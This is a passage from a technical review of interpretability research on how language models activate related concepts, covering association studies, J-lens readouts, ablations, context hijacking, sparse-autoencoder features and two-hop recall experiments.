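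Hayes and Bissett's design would solve this problem, since researchers can fine-tune a model on invented words. But the path from B to C runs through A, and if A always came first in training, the model would have to use the link from A to B in reverse. The reversal curse suggests that it would fail. People have less trouble with reversed associations, at least in priming. The association between "stork" and "baby" runs mainly from "stork" to "baby", but when the delay is short, "baby" speeds up responses to "stork" about as much as "stork" speeds up responses to "baby".

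### Word associations and hidden states

Psychologists often infer the structure of human memory from the words people associate with each other. In a language model, researchers can check this kind of inference against the model's activations. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common nouns.

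In the free-association task, a model received one noun and wrote five associated words. The researchers repeated this 126 times for every noun. In the forced-choice task, the model received a noun with up to 16 others and chose the two most closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, every other noun in the vocabulary appeared once as an option. The two tasks produced more than 17.5 million trials.

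For each task, the researchers made a table $B$ with a row for each noun and a column for each response, adjusted so that very common responses counted less. They compared two nouns by the cosine of their rows, and compared the same nouns inside the model by the cosine of their residual-stream vectors at layer $\ell$:

$$S^{\text{beh}}_{ij} = \cos(B_i, B_j), \qquad S^{\text{hid}}_{\ell,ij} = \cos(e_{\ell,i}, e_{\ell,j})$$

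Here $e_{\ell,i}$ is the vector for noun $i$ minus the average over all nouns. They correlated the two kinds of similarity across 500,000 pairs of nouns, at every layer after the first token vectors. For comparison, they did the same with similarities from other sources. The table gives the averages over all models, layers and prompt types.

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's hidden states |
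|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice matched the hidden states much better than free association, which matched them no better than FastText did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. In free association, a model can answer with any word, so two nouns often share few responses and their similarity is hard to estimate. In forced choice, all responses come from the same 5,000 nouns.

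The best-matching layer depended on how the researchers obtained the vectors. When the prompt focused on the noun, for example by asking what it means, forced choice matched best about 30% of the way through the model. When they averaged each noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match came about 72% of the way through. The results therefore don't identify a single layer where a model stores its associations.

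All the models also shared much of the structure. The researchers predicted each model's hidden-state similarities from FastText, BERT and the other models, then added that model's own responses to the predictors. This raised the share of variance explained by an average of 2.2 percentage points for forced choice and 0.2 for free association.

The study measures how similar directions are, so it can't show that one concept activates another. "Lion" and "tiger" count as similar in the free-association data if they lead to the same responses, even if neither word ever leads to the other. Schiekiera and colleagues describe their results as correlational and suggest changing activations to see whether the associations change.

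### Naming animals

People asked to name as many animals as they can tend to name several of one kind, such as farm animals, before switching to another, such as sea animals. One explanation compares this with foraging, in which an animal leaves a patch as its food runs out. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of the same process in five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model the task 100 times and counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it.

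They used the J-lens on four of the models and defined the J-space as the 25 highest-scoring words at each layer, a simpler definition than the sparse sum. They then counted how many of those words were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. The model was more likely to switch categories when this count was lower, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.43 in the middle layers.

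A model could also switch because it has already named most of the animals in a category. Leckie and colleagues therefore tested whether the J-space count predicted switches better than the number of animals left in the whole category. In Gemma 2 9B, it did in all but the last fifth of the layers. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, it did only in the last fifth, where the lens may mostly show the next word. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was not significantly better at any depth. With 15 words instead of 25, the J-space count was also better in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. The evidence that switching depends on the J-space, and not just on the category running out, is therefore strong only for Gemma 2 9B.

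The lens also showed labels for the categories, such as "water" for sea animals. A category's label became more active before the model switched to that category. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.16 higher just before the switch than before a switch to an unrelated category, and 1.71 higher at the switch, when the model produced the new animal's name. Subject enrichment could therefore account for much of the difference. The smaller rise beforehand is more interesting because the new animal was not yet in the text.

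Labels for other categories also rose before a switch, though less, and then dropped sharply. Leckie and colleagues suggest that the categories compete and that the winner suppresses the others. The simple spreading rule can't produce this suppression because all its links pass on positive activation.

They then intervened while a model was still naming animals from one category, by adding a direction for another:

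$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + s\,r_\ell\,d_\ell$$

Here $d_\ell$ has length 1, $r_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $s$ sets the strength. For most models $s$ was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. One version of $d_\ell$ averaged the J-lens vectors of animals in the target category, and the other used the vector of a category label. The first made Gemma 2 9B name an animal from the target category next in up to 68% of cases, and the second did so in up to 45%.

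Adding the animals' own directions worked best near the end of the network, where it may do little more than raise the scores of their names. Adding the label's direction is closer to spreading activation, since strengthening "water" produced an animal such as a dolphin rather than the word "water". In most models, adding the label worked best in the middle or later-middle layers, which leaves more layers to get from the label to an animal. But the J-lens vector for "water" may overlap with those for sea animals, in which case adding it partly strengthened the animals directly. Measuring the animals' activations layer by layer after adding the label would help distinguish the two explanations.

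Leckie and colleagues also looked for a direction that represents switching in general. They trained a classifier to predict a switch from the activation just before it and tested it on categories it had not seen. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier scored a switch higher than a non-switch up to 72% of the time (chance is 50%). Adding the direction at layer 26 raised the model's switch rate from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 7%. At the most effective layers, these changes were larger across the models than those from random directions, although subtracting worked less well in one of the Llama models.

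The intervention may have lowered the switch rate partly by making the model worse at avoiding repetition. In the sample list published for that condition, the model kept repeating "cow", "pig" and "goat", although the prompt asked for different animals.

### Simulated spreading on word networks

Some studies simulate spreading activation on a network built from language models' answers. Abramski and colleagues used existing datasets in which people and three language models responded to about 12,000 words, with 100 sets of three responses per word. They connected words to their responses and weighted the links by frequency. They then activated "woman" or "man" and measured how much activation reached stereotypically female or male adjectives.

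Kinney (2025), in *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, asked two versions of Gemini 1.5 for the relations among 4,988 words and built 32 networks from the answers. The further a word was from its prime in a network, the more slowly people recognised it, and this held for all 32 networks. The smaller model's networks predicted response times better, even though about a quarter of its links included a word that wasn't on the list, compared with 6% for the larger model. Kinney attributes the better predictions to the smaller model's denser networks.

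These results show that models can produce useful maps of human associations. They don't show that activation spreads inside a model, because the researchers supplied the spreading rule. Abramski and colleagues say their method works at the level of output, and they treat the networks as a proxy for the model's internal representations. The correlation of 0.18 that Schiekiera and colleagues report for free association suggests that the proxy is loose.

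In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built separate networks from associations, definitions and categories. The three networks had distinct structures for people but not for Mistral or Llama 3, and the researchers conclude that the models lack some human-like knowledge of categories. This conclusion is also based on the models' written answers, and a model can encode information that a particular prompt does not elicit.

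### Fixed layers instead of a loop

The simulations also differ from a transformer in how activation moves. In a word network, activation can go from "lion" to "tiger" and back, and the same links are available at every step. Abramski and colleagues run the rule for twice as many steps as it takes to get between the two words that are farthest apart, but they could run it for longer. A transformer passes activation forward through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. It has no loop within one pass, so if a late layer activates "tiger", the model can't go back and use a link to "stripes" that exists only in an earlier layer.

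The model's only loop is between passes, through the text it writes. Once it has added "shark" to a list of animals, that word goes through every layer from the start. The model can therefore move from one animal to the next over many passes, even if activation doesn't spread far within any one pass.

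## Whether related concepts help produce the answer

On the largest-planet question, a model makes a single pass through its layers before it outputs "Jupiter". A related concept can help only if it becomes active before the later layers determine the answer and makes "Jupiter" more likely relative to the alternatives. Each of the obvious candidates has trouble meeting one of these conditions.

"Gas giant" could well be active early, since the words "largest" and "planet" might be enough to activate it. But it fits Saturn as well as Jupiter. In an invented example with three candidates, Jupiter has a score of 5, and Saturn and Earth each have 4. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21%. If "gas giant" adds 2 to both Jupiter and Saturn, the probabilities become 71%, 26% and 4%. The concept raises Jupiter's probability only by lowering Earth's. Jupiter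 is still about 2.7 times as likely as Saturn, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, presumably "largest".

The concept "Great Red Spot" does single out Jupiter, but it may become active too late to help the model find the planet. If the model activates it as one of Jupiter's attributes, the model must have computed Jupiter already. The concept could still reinforce Jupiter in the remaining layers. It could also become active earlier if the model links "largest planet" directly to "Great Red Spot".

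### Readable but unused

A concept can meet both conditions and still have no effect, because later layers may not use it. The clearest evidence is the experiment described earlier from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which "Spanish" was readable in all four tasks. Swapping it for "French" at the question's tokens changed the answer on essentially every trial when the task was to name the language or work something out from it. The swap had almost no effect on the other two tasks, one of which was to continue the passage.

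Continuing a Spanish text requires some information about its language, so the model must have had that information in another form or taken it from a part of the text that the swap didn't reach. The result shows only that the readable representation of the word "Spanish" wasn't what kept the continuation in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks involving line length. They used eleven passages with lines of a fixed width and swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. On one passage, the swap changed the model's answer about line length from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from "F" to "S". But when the model continued the text, it still broke the line in the same place. The lens shows no numbers during that task.

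Information can therefore affect the answer without being readable. For the planet question, the model could be using the fact that Jupiter is a gas giant even if "gas" never appeared in the middle layers.

### Removing the strongest concepts

Swapping tests one concept at a time. To find out which tasks need such concepts at all, Gurnee and colleagues removed many of them at once. At every token position in a band of layers, they found the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors and took each one out of the activation:

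$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

Here $v$ is the J-lens vector. They ran light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation, covering different ranges of layers. They spared any word that was among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt the reasoning that leads to an answer without removing the answer itself. At the end of the planet question, this rule would spare "Jupiter" and probably several other planets, but the ablation could still remove "gas" or "storm".

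Heavy ablation reduced the model's accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to near zero. It had much less effect on ordinary text, where predictions at most positions changed little. The predictions that did change tended to depend on something the model had worked out from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the removed concepts, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

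They then tested the ablated Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with heavy ablation | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (finding an answer in a given passage), sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, picking the odd one out |
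| Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 | TriviaQA (trivia questions without answer options), two-hop questions, analogies, Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets |
| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | GSM8K (school mathematics problems), in two versions |

On GSM8K, the ablation hurt the model much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing a result down saves the model from holding it internally. That is plausible, but the ablation's exemption for likely next tokens may also have contributed. Each intermediate result the model writes out is at some point the next token, so the ablation spares it there, which never happens when the model answers directly.

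The ablation is evidence that concepts other than the answer matter for many tasks, but it doesn't show which ones, because it removes ten at a time. It can also weaken concepts it is supposed to spare, because J-lens vectors overlap. In the earlier example, Jupiter's vector is $(1, 0)$ and Neptune's is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the activation is $(4, 0)$, which is pure Jupiter, removing Neptune's direction leaves $(2.56, -1.92)$. The projection onto Jupiter drops from 4 to 2.56, even though Neptune was never active. Removing "planet" or "storm" could weaken "Jupiter" in the same way.

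### Whether one-step recall is automatic

Gurnee and colleagues class one-step factual recall as automatic, meaning that it doesn't depend on the J-space, though their own results on this are mixed. If they are right, the model should still answer the planet question correctly after the ablation, and "gas giant", at least in the form the J-lens detects, would not help produce the answer.

The MMLU result supports them only partly, because multiple-choice options put the correct answer in the prompt and the model only has to recognise it. It also outputs only a letter, which the ablation would normally spare. TriviaQA gives no options, and the ablated model did much worse than Haiku on it. Gurnee and colleagues explain this by grouping TriviaQA with tasks that require the model to infer something before answering. Some trivia questions take more than one step, and longer answers might suffer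 because the ablation spares only likely next tokens. Still, the planet question is more like a TriviaQA question than an MMLU one.

Another experiment supports the claim better. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They selected 63 for which the model could reliably name the concept when asked, and avoid it when asked to name something else of the same kind. They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept, in this case "France", between 38% and 54% of the way through the model. The model could still name France about as well as before. But when told to name a country that the sentence did not describe, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind, by an equal amount, had a smaller effect.

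Getting from croissants and the Louvre to France is quite similar to getting from "largest planet" to Jupiter. In this range of layers, the model apparently needed the readable form of the answer to avoid the answer, but not to produce it. Removing the vector later, between 75% and 92% of the way through the model, made "France" less likely under both instructions. By that point, the vector seems to stand for the word the model is about to output.

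Swaps on one-step facts suggest the opposite. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Across all the country pairs they tried, the new country's answer was the model's top answer in 42 of 48 cases. The same kind of swap on simple number relations worked in none of 48 cases, though some worked at double strength.

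The two results are compatible, because a swap adds one concept as well as removing another. The later layers may respond to an added "China" even if they can produce the answer without "France". A successful swap shows that the model can use a representation, while removing the representation without replacing it tests whether the model needs it.

The word "automatic" is a further problem, because Gurnee and colleagues propose that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, automatic tasks survive the ablation by construction, so the claim that they survive can't be used to predict what will happen on an untested task. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell in advance which tasks will need the J-space. A fairer test of one-step recall would use only questions like the largest-planet one, which take a single step,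 have one-word answers and offer no options to choose from.

### When associations cause errors

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* that related concepts can also push a model away from the right answer, at least when the related words are in the prompt. GPT-2 correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but it answered "Chicago" when the prompt first stated, truthfully, that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago. The researchers call this context hijacking, because the added text changes the model's answer without changing any of the facts.

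Larger or more heavily trained models were harder to mislead. A version of Gemma 2B trained to follow instructions could handle "not" to some extent, and was misled only after the researchers added another sentence, about the Chicago River. For LLaMA-2 7B, they repeated the sentence about Chicago several times.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the effect on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts that Meng and colleagues built for their editing experiments. Each fact has a true answer and a false one, such as Paris and Guam. They put a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before the prompt up to five times and counted how often the false answer became more likely than the true one. This happened much more often with the added sentence than without it, and more often with each repetition. True sentences, such as one saying that the Eiffel Tower is not in Guam, had a similar effect.

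Much of this could be copying, since the false answer is in the prompt and attention can carry it straight to the output. But Jiang and colleagues also found that a related word could be enough to produce the false answer. For example, mentioning "France" could make a model wrongly answer "French". This is closer to how "gas giant" would have to help produce "Jupiter", because the word that shifts the answer isn't the answer itself.

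To explain how this might work, they built a simplified memory task. Every token in an artificial vocabulary has a list of yes-or-no properties. The model sees $L$ tokens that tend to share most of their properties with a hidden target, and has to name the target. Jiang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can solve this task in a very simple way. Attention averages the tokens in the context, and one weight matrix then gives each possible answer $t$ the score

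$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{\text{number of context tokens that differ from } t \text{ in exactly one property}}{L}$$

If the context is long enough and contains no noise, the error rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the learned matrix in trained models of this kind with the constructed one hardly changed their accuracy.

A loose version of the planet question shows how the same rule can both help and mislead. Suppose Jupiter's close neighbours are "largest", "giant" and "storm", and Saturn's are "giant", "rings" and "Titan". In a context with "largest" and "giant", Jupiter scores 2 out of 2 and Saturn 1 out of 2. Now suppose the context also says, correctly, that the answer is not the planet with the famous rings and the moon Titan. The rule ignores "not", so "rings" and "Titan" count for Saturn. If we count only words on either list, Saturn now scores 3 out of 4 and Jupiter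 2 out of 4, so the rule gives the wrong answer.

Real models have many layers and take account of word order, so this is at best a partial explanation. Jiang and colleagues didn't look inside GPT-2 or LLaMA to check whether anything similar happens there. They also tested only open models, most of them small, and suspect that larger ones are harder to mislead. As a sign that the problem isn't limited to small models, they cite an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Asked for the surname of a guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, GPT-4 answered "Presley" instead of "Perkins". Both men were rock singers, and most people associate the phrase much more strongly with Presley, but only Perkins was the son of an actor.

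On the planet question, a model that relied only on how well each planet fits "gas giant" could easily answer "Saturn", because it would miss the deciding detail, "largest". Context hijacking is good evidence that associations can affect recall, but weaker evidence about concepts the model activates by itself, because the researchers supplied the words.

### Features that respond to words

To test a concept that the model activates by itself, a researcher needs a direction that actually represents that concept. A feature can look like a match because it responds to a word that usually accompanies the concept. This risk is especially high with abstract features. For example, a feature that seems to represent comparing sizes might only respond to the word "largest".

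Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined the "reasoning features" found by a common method, which compares how active each feature is on written-out reasoning and on ordinary web text and keeps those with the largest difference. They used six open models and took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then took text without any reasoning and inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each feature. This made 45% to 90% of the features measurably more active, depending on the combination.

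This range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of features had a large effect. They also counted only the most effective of several ways of inserting the words, which makes finding a response more likely.

The features that didn't respond to inserted words went through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, received examples of text that activated a feature and proposed what the feature detected. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded the original reasoning so that the feature should stay inactive. The first kind of text counted as a counterexample if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on the reasoning samples, and the second kind if it stayed below 5%. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features and judged that none was a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded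 to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

They give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might prefer such phrases. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue word, which adds 1 unit along its own direction. The reasoning itself has the same total length but varies from text to text, so it spreads over $n$ perpendicular directions, with $1/\sqrt n$ in each. For a direction that contains an amount $a$, the autoencoder chooses the activity $z$ that minimises

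$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The best choice is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, every direction loses 0.1. The cue keeps 0.9 of its 1 unit. If the reasoning spreads over 25 directions, each contains 0.2 and keeps only half of it. With 100 directions, each contains 0.1 and nothing is left. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this with random amounts, in which the part that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

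The result is a good reason to distrust labels, but it doesn't show that models lack internal representations of reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that such a representation could be spread over many features or combine reasoning with surface cues. A search for counterexamples that runs for up to ten rounds may also reject features that track reasoning imperfectly.

They also strengthened three of the features in Gemma 3 12B and describe the changes in accuracy as minimal or negative. But some drops were large. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Strengthening these features clearly affects the model's output, but such strong interventions can disrupt a model whatever the features represent. The drops are hard to interpret without a comparison with random directions of the same strength.

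### An experiment for the planet question

An experiment could settle fairly directly whether "gas giant" helps a model arrive at "Jupiter". The researcher would remove the "gas giant" direction while the model processes the question, then measure how much more likely the model still is to answer "Jupiter" than "Saturn" or "Earth".

The first step is to find a direction for "gas giant". The phrase has no J-lens vector, but Gurnee and colleagues describe a substitute called the template lens. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear. They averaged the model's activations at those points, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for correlations between dimensions. They used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, both of which are several tokens long, and the composer's nationality in the model's answer changed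 from Russian to German.

For "gas giant", the passages would have to avoid planet names. Otherwise the direction could partly represent Jupiter itself, and removing it would lower Jupiter's score for that reason alone. The direction would also need to pass a test like that of Ma and colleagues, responding to a description of a huge planet made of hydrogen and helium but not to a sentence about a giant gas company.

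With a direction $d$ of length 1, the removal and its control are

$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (d^\top h)\,d, \qquad h_{\text{control}} = h - (d^\top h)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random direction of length 1. The control subtracts a vector of the same length. Simply removing the activation's own component along $r$ would be too easy a comparison, because a random direction has almost no overlap with an activation that has thousands of dimensions. The researcher would repeat this with many random directions to see how much the scores vary by chance. A stricter set of controls would use directions that overlap with Jupiter and Saturn as much as $d$ does but are otherwise random.

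The main measurement is the difference between two scores,

$$M = z_{\text{Jupiter}} - z_{\text{Saturn}} = \log\frac{P(\text{Jupiter})}{P(\text{Saturn})}$$

Replacing Saturn with Earth in this difference shows whether the concept separates giant planets from the rest. In the example at the start of this section, removing "gas giant" would reduce Jupiter's lead over Earth from 3 to 1 but leave its lead over Saturn at 1. The table gives the most likely explanation for each result. It counts a result as a change only if it is clearly larger than what the controls produce.

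| Jupiter's lead over Earth | Jupiter's lead over Saturn | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | "Gas giant" narrows the choice, and something else picks Jupiter |
| Falls | Falls | The direction favours Jupiter in particular, or contains part of its representation |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | "Gas giant" is a by-product, or other parts of the model make up for its loss |

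Removing the direction could also increase Jupiter's lead, which would mean that the direction had been making Jupiter less likely. Similarly, "Turkish" became more likely when Guo and colleagues removed a feature from Gemma 2 9B.

The researcher should repeat the removal in different ranges of layers, because the timing of the effect matters as much as its size. If "gas giant" helps the model find Jupiter, removing it should reduce Jupiter's probability most in the layers before Jupiter appears in the readout. A useful check is to try questions with other answers, such as "The smallest planet is". Removing "gas giant" there should not make Mercury less likely. If it does, the removal is probably suppressing planet names in general.

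The same procedure would work for "Great Red Spot". Only Jupiter has this storm, so if the model uses the concept to produce the answer, removing it should reduce Jupiter's lead over Saturn as well as over Earth. If "Great Red Spot" becomes active only after "Jupiter" does, removing "Jupiter" in the middle layers should weaken "Great Red Spot", while removing "Great Red Spot" should reduce Jupiter's lead only slightly, if at all, near the final layers.

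## How one recalled concept leads to the next

To complete the prompt "The best-known storm on the largest planet is called" in a single forward pass, a model has to infer the intermediate concept, or bridge entity, Jupiter from "the largest planet", make it available to later layers, and recall Jupiter's best-known storm.

The model can't identify Jupiter before it reaches the word "planet", and it produces its answer at "called". Attention therefore has to carry Jupiter, or something computed from it, from "planet" to "called". The layers that receive Jupiter also need a link from it to its storm. If only the first ten layers contain that link and the model identifies Jupiter in layer 15, the second hop fails.

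A readout that supports this route would show Jupiter before the Great Red Spot. It should also change with the description, so if the prompt asks about the planet farthest from the Sun, Neptune should replace Jupiter. If Jupiter still comes first, the model may only be associating Jupiter with storms.

Replacing Jupiter with Neptune, as described earlier, would test whether the model uses Jupiter. If it does, making the swap in layers where the answer is not yet readable should change the answer from "Great Red Spot" to "Great Dark Spot". Both answers begin with "Great", so the researcher would have to compare the later words. A question about the planet's largest moon avoids this problem, because the same swap should change the answer from Ganymede to Triton.

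### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a two-hop answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two hops, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

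To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a map of how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. They began by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using 30 million sparsely active features. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they add error nodes that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and keep them fixed. The input to any feature $j$ is then a simple sum,

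$$u_j = b_j + \sum_i a_i\,w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of an earlier node $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its direct effect on $j$, and $b_j$ is an offset. Each term $a_i w_{ij}$ is an edge in the graph. Finally, the researchers remove nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, and group features with related meanings by hand.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" activates a "say a capital" group, which makes the model name a capital. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" activate "say Austin". Another edge goes directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

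Both can contribute. Suppose, for illustration, that "say Austin" receives 4 from Texas, 3 from "say a capital" and 1 from Dallas, and has an offset of −2, making its input 6. Without Texas, the input drops to 2, so "say Austin" is weaker but still active.

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features left Texas largely unchanged but weakened "say a capital". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

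The researchers then replaced Texas with California. To find the California features, they drew a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but only when they activated them more strongly.

The swap is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. It is much weaker evidence about how important that direct link is, because pushing Texas below zero while adding California can overpower the link's effect. A better test would be to set Texas to exactly zero and measure how much more likely Austin remains than other state capitals.

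Attribution graphs have other limits. Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they can't show why attention moved information about Texas to the last position. The intervention method also guarantees some of the agreement with the graphs, because it holds the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

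*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared the Dallas and Oakland graphs, among others, for Gemma 2 2B. About 64% of the features carried over when the place changed, mostly in early layers (layer 6.3 on average). Features that promote a particular output word came later, at layer 16.4 on average, and were more specific to one prompt. This is consistent with a general procedure that ends in a specific answer. But the two prompts differ only in the name of the city, so many of the shared features may just respond to words that appear in both.

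### Swapping the unstated step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested how often models take the two-step route by using J-lens swaps, which exchange the amounts of two concepts in an activation. In the example described earlier, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. The researchers then wrote 50 two-hop questions and replaced each bridge entity with a random concept of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fit the new bridge became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

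These rates are high, because random guessing would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new bridge. A failure can mean that the model took a shortcut, that the swap was incomplete, or that the model didn't know the relevant fact about the replacement.

The same method works on steps that aren't facts about the world. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

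In a rhyming couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended in "the coming fight". When researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

Swapping the bridge concept might work by inserting the answer directly. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", then replacing "spider" with "ant" also replaces a little "8" with "6", and the model might not need a second hop. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the bridge with swaps of the answer in different ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked only by inserting the answer, both should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, as expected if the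 model computes "spider" before "8", because there is little "8" to swap until the model has computed it. The comparison covers only successful swaps, so it doesn't explain the other 30%.

Another objection is that the J-lens vectors might be a minor part of how the model represents the bridge. To check this, the researchers built a second representation of each bridge entity without the lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the entity through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the bridge entities.

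They split this representation into a J-space component, which is a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance. They then swapped one part at a time on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
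| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space amounts held at their original values | 6% |

Swapping the small J-space component had more than twice the effect of swapping the much larger remainder. The drop from 28% to 6% when the J-space amounts were held fixed suggests that swapping the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to add the new bridge to the J-space. But holding those amounts fixed also keeps the original bridge in place, so the two parts of the representation encode different bridges. The 6% shows that the remainder rarely determines the answer in that case, though it may still contribute when both parts encode the same bridge. Swapping only the J-space component also creates a mismatch, and the answer then matched the J-space component in 61% of trials.

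### One concept, several questions

For the second hop to work generally, later layers must be able to look up different facts about the same bridge. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked different questions about a named concept. As described earlier, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap was the same in each prompt, so the question must have determined which fact about China the model retrieved.

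The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked most reliably between countries and poorly between number words.

Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their J-lens vectors, and number words were the weakest. The prompts also name the country, so they test only the second hop. In a two-hop question, the model has to work out the country first, which leaves fewer layers for looking up the fact.

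The researchers also followed a chain with two unstated steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. None of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens readout in the first third of the model. They then rose through the rankings together and separated at about 71% of the model's depth. 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. When the researchers replaced activations, they found that the same depths mattered for the answer.

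The three numbers reach the top in the order of the calculation, but they all start rising early. If the model worked strictly one step at a time, 49 shouldn't appear until it had computed 42. The model may have computed a rough estimate of the answer early on. The numbers may also share directions, so that representing 21 also raises the scores of other numbers. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 counted the characters in a 40-character line, the readout also contained 39, 41 and 43.

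### When the bridge comes too late

A model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge between the two facts and Yoko Ono is the answer. They built 82,020 such questions and tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

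Biran and colleagues first removed questions that a model could answer with part of the information missing. A model that also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is", for example, might have linked the song to her directly. A filter like this might well reject the storm question, since a model could answer "Great Red Spot" to almost any question about a famous storm on a planet. For each model, the researchers then compared questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

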